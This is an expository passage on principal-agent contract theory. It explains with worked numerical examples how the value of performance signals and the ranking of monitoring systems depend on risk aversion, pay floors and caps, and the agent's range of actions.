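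In their model, the principal sees both the output and the extra signal, and each combination of the two has a likelihood ratio. The signal has value if and only if every combination with the highest ratio shares its output level with a combination that has a different ratio. Otherwise, some output level has the highest ratio whatever the signal is, and the principal can do no worse by ignoring the signal and paying only for that output.

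Their first example has two outputs and a signal that is either 1 or 0:

| Output and signal | High effort | Low effort | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High output, signal 1 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 8/3 |
| High output, signal 0 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 8/3 |
| Low output, signal 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Low output, signal 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The signal is informative when output is low, because signal 1 then points more strongly to low effort. But the principal pays only for high output, when the signal is uninformative. With an effort cost of 1, the payments for the two high-output combinations must add up to 24/5, so the principal can pay 12/5 for high output whatever the signal. The expected cost is 8/5, the same as without the signal. Because the agent is risk-neutral, the principal could also split the 24/5 unevenly between the two signals, but this would not lower the expected cost.

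Chaigneau and colleagues also describe their condition in words, saying that a signal is useful only if it changes the likelihood ratio at the output that had the highest ratio without it. This description is narrower than the condition they prove. The near misses above change the ratio only among failures, which had the lower ratio without the signal, yet they still cut the cost from 2 to 1.11. The formal condition correctly counts this signal as useful because it depends on the highest ratio after the signal is added.

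### When payments also have a ceiling

Paying everything on one signal can require a larger bonus than the principal can afford. Suppose it can pay at most 2.5 for any result. The coarse-test contract just fits under this cap, and so does the contract for the sharper test. With graded passes, however, the principal can't pay the required 2.86 for a distinguished pass. A payment of 2.5 gives only 0.35 × 2.5 = 0.875 of the incentive it needs. To get the remaining 0.125, it also has to pay 2.5 for a plain pass, which makes the contract the same as the coarse-test one, with a cost of 2.

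The cap therefore removes the whole saving from graded passes, the cheapest monitor when there was no cap, while the sharper test still costs 1.29. A slightly looser cap of 2.75 restores part of the saving, because the principal can then pay 2.75 for a distinguished pass and 0.75 for a plain one, at an expected cost of 1.40.

With a cap on pay, the principal pays the maximum for the signal with the highest likelihood ratio, then for the next highest, and so on until the agent has enough reason to take care. Distinguishing between two signals saves money only if the principal would then pay different amounts for them. Under the cap of 2.5, both kinds of pass already earn the maximum and both kinds of failure earn nothing, so neither set of grades saves money.

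*Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) studied this kind of cap when output is continuous. The principal can't pay the agent more than the work produced. When higher output is always stronger evidence of effort, the best contract pays the agent the entire output if it exceeds a threshold and nothing otherwise. Chaigneau and colleagues (2014) added a signal to this contract and found that the signal has value if and only if it changes the likelihood ratio at the threshold, because everywhere else the agent already gets the least or the most the limits allow.

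Chaigneau and colleagues conclude that a principal should investigate results close to the threshold, which can be high or low, and leave much better and much worse results alone. If the manager loses everything in a catastrophe anyway, finding out whether bad luck or neglect caused it doesn't change the manager's pay. The 2017 version of their paper gives the example of Enron, where investors noticed the misleading accounts only when the company was already going bankrupt.

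Most signals still have some value under this result, because a signal that changes the evidence at nearly every level of output will usually change it at the threshold too. A signal is worthless only if there is some reason it adds no evidence at the threshold.

Such reasons are easier to find for a third limit from Innes's work. Under the threshold contract, the agent's pay jumps at the threshold, so an agent just short of it could gain by secretly borrowing money to top up the output. To prevent this, Innes required that the agent's pay never rise faster than output. The best contract then pays the agent only the part of output above the threshold. In a company with outside investors, the investors' claim is then a debt, and the threshold is the amount the company must repay.

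*When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2021, revised 2026) shows that an additional signal never changes this form of contract. The signal can move only the threshold, and only if it is informative about effort once the principal knows that output exceeded the threshold. In the paper's example, a drug company's manager can raise the chance that a clinical trial succeeds. Output exceeds the threshold if the trial succeeds and falls below it if the trial fails, whatever the state of the economy. The economy affects how much the company sells, and so what a given output reveals about effort, but it doesn't affect whether output exceeds the threshold. The manager's contract should therefore ignore the state of the economy.

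The value of reducing noise in output also depends on the threshold. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, use the same kind of contract and reduce noise without changing average output. For a given threshold, this lowers expected pay, because the agent gains from luck that raises output, while the floor on pay protects it from luck that lowers output. Reducing noise also changes the reward for effort. If the threshold is low, a hard-working agent is less likely to miss it through bad luck, so effort is rewarded more reliably. If the threshold is so high that the agent can reach it only with luck, less noise makes reaching it less likely. This weakens the incentive to work, which offsets some of the saving.

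The 2014 paper eventually became *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2021), which the *Review of Financial Studies* published in 2022. By then the question had changed from whether a signal should affect pay to how. The later model allows for a risk-averse agent and any level of effort, but pay is still zero below a threshold, and no signal can change that part of the contract. Above the threshold, a signal that suggests poor performance can still raise pay. For example, a large number of competitors may suggest that a manager failed to develop products good enough to keep rivals out. But it also makes any given level of output harder to achieve, and if this second effect is stronger, the principal should lower the threshold and pay the manager more.

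## What does a better monitor save when the agent is risk-averse?

With a risk-averse agent, a better monitor can save the principal money even if the agent earns no rent, because the principal can create the same incentive with less risk and pay a smaller risk premium. Risk aversion also changes which evidence is worth having. In the running example, grading failures saved nothing when the agent was risk-neutral, but it can save more than grading passes when the agent is risk-averse.

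### How pay should depend on the evidence

Suppose the principal slightly raises the payment after signal s. An extra unit of money is worth u′(t(s)) to the agent, so each extra unit of utility costs the principal 1/u′(t(s)) when the signal appears, and p(s)/u′(t(s)) on average. Each unit of utility added after s raises a careful agent's expected utility by p(s) and the advantage of careful over careless work by p(s) − q(s).

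Let λ be what the principal would save if the agent needed one unit less utility to accept the job, and μ what it would save if careful work needed one unit less incentive. In the cheapest contract, the cost of a small change equals its benefit for every signal, so p(s)/u′(t(s)) = λp(s) + μ(p(s) − q(s)). Dividing by p(s) gives

1/u′(t(s)) = λ + μ(1 − 1/L(s)),

where L(s) is the likelihood ratio. Stole gives this condition for two actions, and Holmstrom derived the version for continuous effort.

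Because u flattens as pay rises, 1/u′ is larger when pay is higher. The multiplier μ must be positive, since otherwise the agent would get the same payment after every signal and have no reason to take care. Pay therefore rises with the likelihood ratio and depends on the signal only through that ratio. The term 1 − 1/L(s) is positive for good news about effort and negative for bad news, and it averages zero when the agent takes care.

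### The informativeness principle

Now suppose the principal can split one signal into two grades. If the grades have different likelihood ratios, the condition requires different payments for them, so using the grades strictly lowers the cost. If they have the same ratio, the cheapest contract pays the same for both, and the principal gains nothing from the split.

The informativeness principle is Holmstrom's 1979 result on adding a signal to a contract. The argument works only if the agent is risk-averse and the principal can both raise and lower payments.

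A signal can be informative even if it concerns something the agent does not control. Holmstrom considers a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Either a part he maintains or a part he does not control may cause the breakdown. Knowing which part failed helps the principal interpret the breakdown, so for the same running time the repairman should earn more if the part he does not control failed. In Holmstrom's accident insurance example, by contrast, a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage. Once an accident has happened, the insurer learns nothing more about care from the size of the damage, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge the same deductible for every accident.

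### What each monitor saves

Suppose the agent values a payment of t at √t and has an outside option worth 2 in utility. Careful work still takes an effort of 1, so the agent needs an average utility of 3 from its pay. A sure payment of 9 provides this, so the first-best cost is 9.

With this utility function, 1/u′(t) = 2√t, so the agent's utility from its payment is a straight line in 1 − 1/L(s). Let V be the variance of 1 − 1/L(s) when the agent works carefully. The line has to average 3, and its slope has to make careful work worth exactly 1 more than careless work. A slope of k gives careful work an advantage of kV, so k = 1/V and

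√t(s) = 3 + (1 − 1/L(s))/V.

The principal's expected payment is the average of the square of this utility, which is 9 + 1/V. The risk premium is therefore 1/V. To calculate V, add up (p(s) − q(s))²/p(s) over all the signals. For the coarse test this gives 0.4²/0.8 + 0.4²/0.2 = 1, so careful work costs 10. The four monitors compare as follows:

| Monitor | Cheapest payments | V | Risk premium | Expected cost |
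|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse test | Pass 12.25, fail 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Sharper test | Pass 9.88, fail 2.94 | 5.44 | 0.18 | 9.18 |
| Graded failures | Pass 10.16, mild failure 8.27, severe failure 0.14 | 2.67 | 0.375 | 9.375 |
| Graded passes | Distinguished pass 14.34, plain pass 9.69, fail 1.45 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 9.90 |

All the payments are above zero, so limited liability makes no difference here. The agent gets exactly its outside option and earns no rent.

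Merging two signals replaces their values of 1 − 1/L with a weighted average, which can only reduce the variance. An informative grade therefore always lowers the risk premium, in line with the principle. Holmstrom suggested that, roughly speaking, a signal is more valuable the more it makes the evidence about effort vary, but he found the idea hard to make precise. With square-root utility, V measures that variation exactly. Xia credits Kim (1995) with a more general comparison based on how spread out the likelihood ratios are.

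### Why rare bad outcomes matter most

Grading failures removes more than 60% of the coarse test's risk premium, while grading passes removes only about 10%. But the monitor that grades passes was the cheapest of the four when the agent was risk-neutral, had no outside option and could not pay fines.

The difference comes from how often a careful agent gets each result. Severe failures happen to 5% of careful agents and 40% of careless ones, and these rates are reversed for distinguished passes. The gap is 35 percentage points either way, so changing the agent's utility by one unit after either result creates the same incentive. But a careful agent rarely incurs the penalty for a severe failure and often gets the bonus for a distinguished pass, so the bonus makes its pay more uncertain. Severe failures contribute 0.35²/0.05 = 2.45 to V, and distinguished passes only 0.35²/0.40 = 0.31.

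Good news can also help only so much, because 1 − 1/L never exceeds 1 however strong the news is, whereas for bad news 1 − 1/L can fall without limit. If careless agents never earned a distinguished pass, and the overall pass rates stayed the same, careful work would still cost 9.83. If instead only 1% of careful agents had severe failures, and the overall failure rates stayed the same, careful work would cost 9.06.

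Mirrlees (1999) took this idea to its limit in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975. He gave conditions under which a principal can come as close as it likes to the first-best outcome without observing the agent's action. Stole explains the method for normally distributed output. The principal pays a fixed wage unless output is disastrously low, in which case it punishes the agent harshly.

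Suppose output has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 under careful work or 0 under careless work. The principal punishes any output below some threshold, which a careful agent falls below with probability p and a careless one with probability q. The punishment has to reduce the agent's utility by 1/(q − p) units to make careful work worthwhile. A careful agent then loses p/(q − p) units on average, which equals 1/(q/p − 1). The principal has to raise the regular wage enough to make up for this loss, which depends only on q/p, the number of times likelier a careless agent is to be punished.

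With a threshold of −2, about 0.13% of careful agents and 2.3% of careless ones are punished. The punishment has to be 47 units of utility, and a careful agent loses 0.063 units on average. With a threshold of −4, about three careful agents in ten million and three careless ones in a hundred thousand are punished. The punishment has to be about 32,000 units, but a careful agent's average loss is only 0.009. As the threshold falls further, the ratio q/p of the careless agent's chance of punishment to the careful agent's grows without limit, and the cost of careful work approaches the first-best cost.

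The method works only if the principal can make the agent's utility arbitrarily low. An agent with square-root utility can lose no more than the value of its pay, so the method fails. The evidence of carelessness must also become stronger without limit as output falls. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, rule out the method by assuming a bound on that evidence. The method also doesn't carry over to the problem in *Divide and Confer* (2025), which has no payments. Punishments there must cover a range of events instead of a single, extremely unlikely one, and the outcome stays short of the first best.

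A less extreme version works with ordinary payments. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study a principal with many independent signals about a risk-averse agent's action. As the number of signals grows, the cost of a contract with only two wages, one for passing and one for failing, approaches the first-best cost at the same exponential rate as the cost of the best possible contract. To achieve this rate, the principal must set the most lenient pass mark that still gives the agent a reason to take care. With a lot of data, the main waste comes from careful agents who fail by bad luck, and a lenient pass mark makes such failures rare. If pay instead rises linearly with the agent's score, the cost approaches first-best much more slowly.

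Two independent runs of the coarse test show the advantage of leniency. Suppose the agent again has an outside option of 2. Careful work costs the principal 9.375 if pay is cut only when the agent fails both tests, and 10, the same as with a single test, if a bonus is paid only when the agent passes both. The best contract, which pays different amounts for two passes, one pass and none, costs 9.33, so the lenient two-level contract achieves most of the possible saving.

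For a risk-neutral agent with a pay floor of zero and no outside option, the stricter rule is cheaper: paying only for two passes costs 1.33, while paying for at least one pass costs 3. Frick and colleagues find that limited liability also matters for a risk-averse agent if it is severe enough to leave the agent with a rent. The principal's cost then approaches the first-best cost more slowly as data accumulate.

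### When the pay floor binds

If the outside option falls from 2 to 0 and the agent still has square-root utility, the first-best cost is 1, because a sure payment of 1 just compensates the agent for its effort. The earlier formula, which assumes no floor, gives a utility of 1 − 2 = −1 after a coarse failure. No payment can provide that, because the lowest possible payment is zero.

As with the risk-neutral agent, any contract that makes this agent work carefully also makes it willing to take the job, so λ is zero. For signals with L(s) above 1, the payment condition becomes 2√t(s) = μ(1 − 1/L(s)). For every other signal, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the principal pays nothing.

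The incentive cost is now 1 divided by the average of (1 − 1/L)² under careful work, where signals with a ratio L of 1 or less count as zero. The table splits this cost into the first-best cost of 1, the rent and the risk premium. The rent is the sure payment the agent would value as much as its actual pay, minus the first-best cost.

| Monitor | Cheapest payments | Rent | Risk premium | Expected cost |
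|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse test | Pass 6.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Sharper test | Pass 2.04 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| Graded failures | Pass 6.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Graded passes | Distinguished pass 7.84, plain pass 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 3.20 |

Graded failures has again lost all its value, as it did with the risk-neutral agent, because the floor holds pay at zero after either kind of failure. Graded passes leaves the agent with slightly less rent than the sharper test but makes its pay much riskier, because almost all of that pay comes from a result that only 40% of careful agents achieve.

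Some extra evidence that would be worthless with a risk-neutral agent is still useful with a risk-averse one. Suppose 6% of careful agents and 4% of careless ones have near misses, which the coarse test counts as failures. A near miss then has a ratio of 1.5. With a risk-neutral agent, the principal would ignore near misses, because it pays only for the signal with the highest ratio, and a pass has a ratio of 2. With the risk-averse agent, it pays for every signal that careful agents produce more often than careless ones, because spreading the rewards across signals reduces the agent's risk. It pays 5.85 for a pass and 2.60 for a near miss, and its expected cost falls from 5 to 4.84.

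The original failure grades become useful again when the outside option exceeds 1, because the principal can then hold back some pay after a severe failure. With an outside option of 1.5, careful work costs 7.25 with the coarse test and 6.65 with graded failures. For the risk-neutral agent, better monitors stopped saving money once the outside option reached 1.

Kadan and Swinkels prove a similar result for continuous output. If the agent would take the job for less, pay should stay at the floor for every level of output that is bad news about effort. They apply this to companies that add incentive pay to a manager's existing salary. The manager has already accepted the job, so the extra pay should start only at share prices that suggest extra effort. For a typical healthy company, they expect it to start close to the current price. Giving the manager shares makes little sense in that case,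 because shares are worth something even at much lower prices. The published version, *Moral hazard with bounded payments* (Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels, 2008), describes the contract under a minimum wage or limited liability as similar to an option.

A floor can also hurt the principal when the chosen contract always pays more than the floor. In Kadan and Swinkels's example, the best contract without a floor might make a salesperson pay the company $10,000 after poor sales. If the law forbids negative pay, the company may ask for a different level of effort, and the best contract for that effort might never pay less than $20,000.

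### A signal that risk aversion does not rescue

Chaigneau and colleagues (2014) give an example to show that limited liability, not risk neutrality, makes some informative signals worthless. Their agent has square-root utility, an effort cost of 1, an outside option of 0 and a pay floor of zero. With high effort, output is high half the time. With low effort, it is always low. The principal also sees a signal of 1 or 0, whose probabilities depend on effort, so when output is low, the signal helps show whether the agent worked.

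The cheapest contract pays 4 for high output and nothing for low output, whatever the signal, and its expected cost is 2. No other contract is as cheap, because varying pay with the signal after high output would expose the agent to risk without improving its incentives. The risk-neutral agent in the paper's other example has more than one cheapest contract.

The example assumes signal probabilities for which low output is never evidence of high effort, whichever signal comes with it. Suppose the signal is 1 with probability 0.5 under high effort and 0.7 under low effort. Low output then has a likelihood ratio of 0.36 with signal 1 and 0.83 with signal 0. Both are below 1, so the floor prevents the principal from using the difference between them.

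If the probability of signal 1 under low effort were only 0.1, low output with signal 1 would have a ratio of 2.5, which would make it evidence of high effort. The principal would reward it, and the expected cost would fall from 2 to about 1.69.

Raising the agent's outside option to 2 shows the effect of the floor more directly. With the probabilities still at 0.5 and 0.7, the floor no longer binds, and the signal reduces the cost of high effort from 10 to 9.76. The agent's risk aversion and the evidence are unchanged, so the floor must have made the signal worthless before. The 2017 version of the paper extends the result to more general contracts for risk-averse agents. Under those contracts too, a signal has no value if it is informative only where the limits on pay already bind.

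### When the agent has more than one way to slack

The informativeness principle can also fail without a pay floor, because Holmstrom's proof considers only small changes in effort. In *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) study the case where the agent might choose a very different action.

In one of their examples, a manager can invest in a project within the company's expertise, shirk, or spend the company's money on an unpromising project of personal interest. A record of the manager's hours in the office would help detect shirking, but it has no value if the manager is tempted only by the personal project, because a manager pursuing it also comes to the office.

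For example, suppose careful work takes an effort of 1 and passes the coarse test 80% of the time, while the personal project takes no effort and passes 40% of the time. Leaving work early takes an effort of 0.8 and passes 70% of the time. The cheapest coarse-test contract makes a pass worth 2.5 units of utility more than a failure. An agent that leaves early saves 0.2 in effort but loses 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 in expected utility from pay, so it prefers to stay. Attendance records could show the principal whether the agent left early, but they would not make careful work any cheaper to incentivise.

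An agent is especially likely to be tempted by large cuts in effort when effort has increasing returns. If a little extra work achieves almost nothing but sustained work may produce a breakthrough, the agent is more likely to consider giving up altogether than working slightly less. A signal that detects only small reductions in effort may then be worthless.

Chaigneau and colleagues therefore propose a stricter requirement, which they call global informativeness. A signal must change the likelihood ratio between the desired action and every alternative. Even this does not guarantee a saving. In their counterexample, high effort takes 1 unit of effort and the agent has two shortcuts that take none. All three actions can produce high or low output, and an extra signal is either 0 or 1. The probabilities of high output with each signal are:

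| Action | High output, signal 0 | High output, signal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One shortcut | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| The other shortcut | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After low output, the signal contains no information. After high output, the principal could discourage one shortcut by paying more for signal 1, but this would make the other shortcut more attractive by the same amount. Paying more for signal 0 would do the reverse. Because the agent is equally tempted by both shortcuts, varying pay with the signal only adds risk, so the cheapest contract ignores the signal.

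The counterexample depends on an exact balance between the shortcuts. If one took slightly more effort than the other, it would be less tempting, and the principal could save money by reducing the payment for the signal that discourages it. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such exceptions have probability zero. In all other cases, a globally informative signal lowers the cost of any action that the principal cannot already obtain at the first-best cost. They also show that no weaker requirement is enough without assumptions about the agent's preferences. If a signal fails to distinguish the desired action from even one alternative, then for a range of effort costs and probabilities, that alternative is the one that tempts the agent, and the signal saves nothing.

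## How can two monitors be ranked when neither is a garbling of the other?

Blackwell's order does not rank graded passes against graded failures or against the sharper test. It leaves many pairs unranked because it places one monitor above another only if the first is at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever the decision. After each signal, a principal decides only how much to pay, so a weaker condition can be enough to rank two monitors. How much weaker depends on the agent's attitude to risk and on the limits on pay.

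### Two monitors that trade places

Monitor P returns a good result, a bad result or a blank. Monitor Q is a pass-fail test that is right 80% of the time.

| Monitor | Signal | Careful | Careless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| | Blank | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| | Bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Q | Pass | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| | Fail | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Suppose the work is equally likely to be careful or careless. Someone guessing which it was is right 80% of the time with Q and 70% with P, so P is not more informative than Q. But P's good result has a likelihood ratio of 5, and garbling Q can't produce a ratio above 4, so Q is not more informative than P either.

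Suppose the agent is risk-neutral, pay can't go below zero and the outside option is 0. Only the highest likelihood ratio matters, and careful work costs the principal 1.25 with P and 1.33 with Q. Now suppose the agent values a payment of t at √t and has an outside option of 2, so the floor on pay no longer matters. The risk premium is 0.52 with P and 0.44 with Q, so careful work costs 9.52 and 9.44. The principal should therefore use P in the first case and Q in the second, although each monitor provides the same evidence in both.

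The ranking switches because of P's blanks. A risk-neutral agent doesn't mind that half of careful work goes unrewarded, as long as the bonus is large enough. For the risk-averse agent, a contract based on P has to create the whole incentive from results that appear less often, so the best one pays between 0.84 and 11.67, a wider range than the 2.78 to 11.11 paid under Q.

In a similar example from Xia, a worker chooses the probability of the outcome the firm wants, at an effort cost equal to the square of that probability, and the firm wants the outcome to be certain. One performance measure always gives a reading and is right 70% of the time, while the other is blank half the time and otherwise right 80% of the time. With a risk-neutral worker and a pay floor of zero, the firm's expected cost is 2.67 using the measure with blanks and 3.50 using the other. If the worker's utility is instead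 the square root of pay, the measure with blanks costs more, at 17.8 against 17.5. The pay floor binds in both cases, so the reversal doesn't depend on the worker having a good outside option.

### Comparing the promises a principal can make

A contract influences the agent only through the expected utility from pay for each action, so Xia compares the lists of expected utilities that are possible with each of two monitors. Let A be one monitor's table of signal probabilities, with a row for each action, and let v list the utility that the contract attaches to each signal. The agent's expected utilities are then Av. If every list that is possible with monitor B is also possible with A, the principal can create any incentive with A that it could create with B. Limits on pay restrict v, and each restriction leads to a different ranking.

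If v can be anything, the achievable lists form the column space of A. Monitor A ranks at least as high as B when B = AG for some matrix G, whose entries can be negative. For a risk-neutral agent without a pay floor, the principal needs only this column-space order to compare monitors, because any action the principal can induce costs the first-best amount.

With two actions, every informative monitor can produce every pair of expected utilities. P and Q therefore tie, even with a test that careful work passes 51% of the time and careless work passes 50% of the time. Differences appear with three actions, as when the work log in the earlier example let the principal induce half-hearted work. The order doesn't measure precision. A three-result monitor that barely distinguishes three actions can rank above a nearly perfect pass-fail test, because two results can't separate three actions in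 every way the principal might need.

If v can't be negative, the achievable lists form the conic span of A, and the condition becomes B = AG with no negative entries in G. When one monitor ranks above another in this order, incentivising a risk-neutral agent with limited liability never costs more under the higher-ranked monitor. This is because the agent's expected utility from pay equals the principal's expected payment, so the same list of expected utilities costs the same under both monitors.

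P ranks above Q in this sense. To copy a payment of 1 for a pass under Q, the principal can use P and pay 19/12 for a good result and 1/12 for a bad one. A careful agent then gets 0.5 × 19/12 + 0.1 × 1/12 = 0.8 on average, and a careless agent gets 0.2, as under Q. Payments can be more than 1, but this is not a garbling, because a garbling would have to turn a good result into a pass with probability 19/12.

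Suppose there is both a floor and a cap, so that v must lie between 0 and 1. The achievable lists then form a shape called a zonotope, and changing the cap only rescales it. The payment of 19/12 exceeds the cap, and no other set of payments within the limits achieves the same result, because under P any contract that gives a careful agent 0.8 gives a careless one at least 0.4. Neither monitor's zonotope contains the other's.

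A cap on payments can therefore reverse the ranking even for a risk-neutral agent. If the principal can pay at most 2 for any result, it can't induce careful work with P. Paying 2 for a good result creates only 80% of the incentive the agent needs, and paying for blanks adds nothing. With Q, a bonus of 1.67 is still enough, and careful work costs the principal 1.33.

Xia proves that, for risk-averse agents too, one monitor is at least as cheap as another in every problem exactly when its zonotope contains the other's. As with Blackwell's order, this result requires that the agent's action not change its attitude to risk. Risk aversion acts much like limits on pay, because large payments may add little utility, which works like a cap, and very low payments may make the agent refuse the job.

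This order requires that the principal can use A to copy any contract that pays 1 for some of B's signals and 0 for the rest. In matrix terms, adding up the columns for any group of B's signals must give a list that A can produce with v between 0 and 1.

| Order | Utilities allowed after each signal | Condition for A to rank at least as high as B | Problems in which A then never costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
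| Column space | Any | B = AG for some matrix G | Risk-neutral agent, no floor |
| Conic span | Zero or more | B = AG, with no negative entries in G | Risk-neutral agent, floor of zero |
| Zonotope | Between 0 and 1 | A can copy every group of B's signals within these limits | Any agent whose attitude to risk doesn't depend on its action |
| Blackwell | – | B = AG, with no negative entries in G and rows that sum to 1 | The same problems as the zonotope order |

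The orders are nested. If A is Blackwell more informative than B, it also ranks at least as high as B in the zonotope order, therefore in the conic-span order, and therefore in the column-space order. The weaker orders rank more pairs of monitors but guarantee a lower cost for fewer types of agent.

Some of these orders coincide in special cases. With only two actions, the zonotope and Blackwell orders are the same, so no weaker order could rank P against Q for all risk-averse agents. If A has no redundant signals, the conic-span, zonotope and Blackwell orders all agree about whether A ranks above B. P's blank is redundant, because paying 1 for a blank has the same effect on expected pay as paying 2/3 for either a good or a bad result. Without a redundant signal, P could not rank above Q in the conic-span order without also ranking above it in Blackwell's.

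### What changes with three actions

Chen derives the zonotope order differently and calls it the linear-Blackwell order. An example adapted from Chen's shows that it can rank two monitors that Blackwell's order can't. Suppose the agent has three actions. One monitor, the identifier, reveals the action half the time and is otherwise blank. The other, the eliminator, always names one of the two actions the agent did not take, picked at random.

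The eliminator is not a garbling of the identifier. A clerk trying to imitate the eliminator from the identifier's reports would have to name some action after a blank, and might name the one the agent took, which the eliminator never does. Someone who has to name an action the agent did not take would always succeed with the eliminator but only five times in six with the identifier.

The lack of a single blurring rule doesn't matter to a principal, who uses only one contract at a time. To copy a contract that pays 1 when the eliminator rules out one particular shortcut, the principal can pay 1 when the identifier reveals either of the other actions, and nothing after a blank. To copy a contract that pays 1 when the eliminator rules out either of two shortcuts, the principal can pay 1 when the identifier reveals the remaining action or returns a blank. No single blurring rule covers both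 cases because the two contracts treat blanks differently.

Chen describes the linear-Blackwell order as matching expectations and garbling as matching distributions. The order requires only that the average payment for each action be the same, while a garbling reproduces all the probabilities. If careful work takes an effort of 1 and the two shortcuts take none, getting careful work from a risk-neutral agent with a pay floor of zero and no outside option costs 1 with the identifier and 2 with the eliminator.

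Matching averages alone doesn't show that a risk-averse agent will be cheaper to incentivise, because the new payments could vary more than the old ones. With one alternative to careful work, the best payment after a signal depends only on the likelihood ratio. With several, it depends on a weighted sum of the ratios, with more weight on the alternatives that tempt the agent most. A monitor that ranks higher in the linear-Blackwell order makes every such sum more spread out, so the principal can discourage the same alternatives at lower cost. Blackwell's order places a stronger condition on how the ratios vary together, which matters for decisions with three or more options but not for setting a single payment.

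This description also gives a test. For every set of weights b, one for each action, compute

Σₛ max(0, Σₐ bₐ A(a, s)).

Monitor A ranks at least as high as B when this sum is never smaller for A than for B. With a weight of 1 on careful work and −1 on careless work, the sum is 0.4 for P and 0.6 for Q. If the weight on careless work is −4.5 instead, the sum is 0.05 for P and 0 for Q. Q has the larger sum in the first case and P in the second, so this order does not rank the two monitors.

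Chen presents the test as much easier than looking for a garbling. This is an advantage when a monitor's results vary continuously, but for small tables like the ones here, a linear program quickly shows whether a garbling exists.

The linear-Blackwell approach also links the range of actions a monitor can induce to the cost of inducing them. Chen shows that, when payments have a floor and a cap, a monitor that can induce every action another can, in every problem, can also induce each of those actions at least as cheaply, and the converse holds too. The column-space order, by contrast, ranks monitors by the actions they can induce when payments have no limits, and generally can't be used to compare their costs. Chen's proof does not assume that the agent considers only small changes in effort.

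### Ranking monitors for one particular action

All these orders have to hold whichever action the principal wants, but a principal that already knows it wants careful work can rank more monitors. Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, study a risk-neutral agent with a limit on fines and a continuous choice of effort. They show that the principal can reduce all its evidence to whether the signal that most favours the desired effort appeared. Any two monitors can then be ranked by the proportional rise in that signal's probability when effort rises slightly.

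In the two-action model, the corresponding number is the highest likelihood ratio. Ranked by this ratio, P falls between graded passes and the sharper test, and Q falls between the sharper test and the coarse test.

The ranking holds only for the action the principal wants. Suppose the work in the "careless" row were the work that required an effort of 1, and the principal wanted that work. The likelihood ratios would be inverted, and the sharper test would cost 1.14, compared with 1.50 for graded passes. In one of Demougin and Fluet's examples, the best signal to reward changes as the principal asks for more effort.

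In another of their examples, the agent's work goes through several independent checks. The best contract pays a bonus only if the work passes all of them, so the agent loses the same bonus whether the work fails one check or several. A careful agent can still earn the bonus most of the time if good work is very likely to pass each check.

For risk-averse agents, how often each signal appears matters too. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, compares the full distributions of likelihood ratios. In the two-action model, the ratio to compare is q(s)/p(s), the inverse of the likelihood ratio, which averages 1 under careful work for all the monitors here. Kim's criterion favours a monitor if its distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning that it can be produced by adding noise with an average of zero to the other's ratios. Kim shows that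 this condition is sufficient to rank the monitors under quite general assumptions about the agent's utility, and that it applies to more pairs than Blackwell's order does. The extra pairs come from problems with many effort levels, where the criterion depends only on small changes around the desired effort. With only two actions, careful and careless work, it coincides with Blackwell's order.

Larmande (2013), in *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems*, finds that when the pay floor binds, a monitor can be better without meeting Kim's criterion. In a model with two outcomes, the principal needs to compare only the likelihood ratios of the high outcome and the effect of effort on its probability. When the floor doesn't bind in that model, Kim's criterion is necessary and sufficient.

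For example, suppose a strict test passes 50% of careful agents and 5% of careless ones. A pass is much stronger evidence of care than under the coarse test (a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 2), but a failure is weaker evidence of carelessness (0.53 instead of 0.33), so Kim's criterion doesn't rank the two. If the outside option is 0 and the floor binds, the principal pays nothing for a failure under either test. The strict test needs a bonus worth 2.22 units of utility instead of 2.5, and careful agents collect it less often, so it is cheaper whatever the agent's attitude to risk. With square-root utility, the strict test costs 2.47 and the coarse test costs 5. If the outside option rises to 2, the floor stops binding and the strict test's weaker evidence of carelessness matters. The strict test then costs 10.23 and the coarse test costs 10.

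Larmande's other limit is that Kim's criterion is not sufficient when an agent, like the manager tempted by a personal project, might make a large change in effort. The monitor that the criterion ranks lower may then be cheaper.

Kim's criterion is also incomplete. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* points out that it can seldom rank the monitors that result from two different auditing policies. The paper extends the criterion using the inverse utility function, which gives the payment needed to provide each level of utility. If this function's third derivative always has the same sign, the principal can often rank two policies by also considering, roughly, whether the spread in the likelihood ratios comes from unusually good or unusually bad news. With square-root utility, the inverse function is v² and its third derivative is zero, so the variance V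 of 1 − 1/L is enough to rank every pair of monitors for which the floor doesn't bind.

### When the agent's job is to find something out

The right ranking also depends on what the agent is hired to do. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025), the principal hires an agent to learn about the world instead of changing it. For example, a firm might pay a consultant to predict whether a product will be profitable in the long run. The firm can't wait years to find out, so it bases pay on the consultant's report and early sales data.

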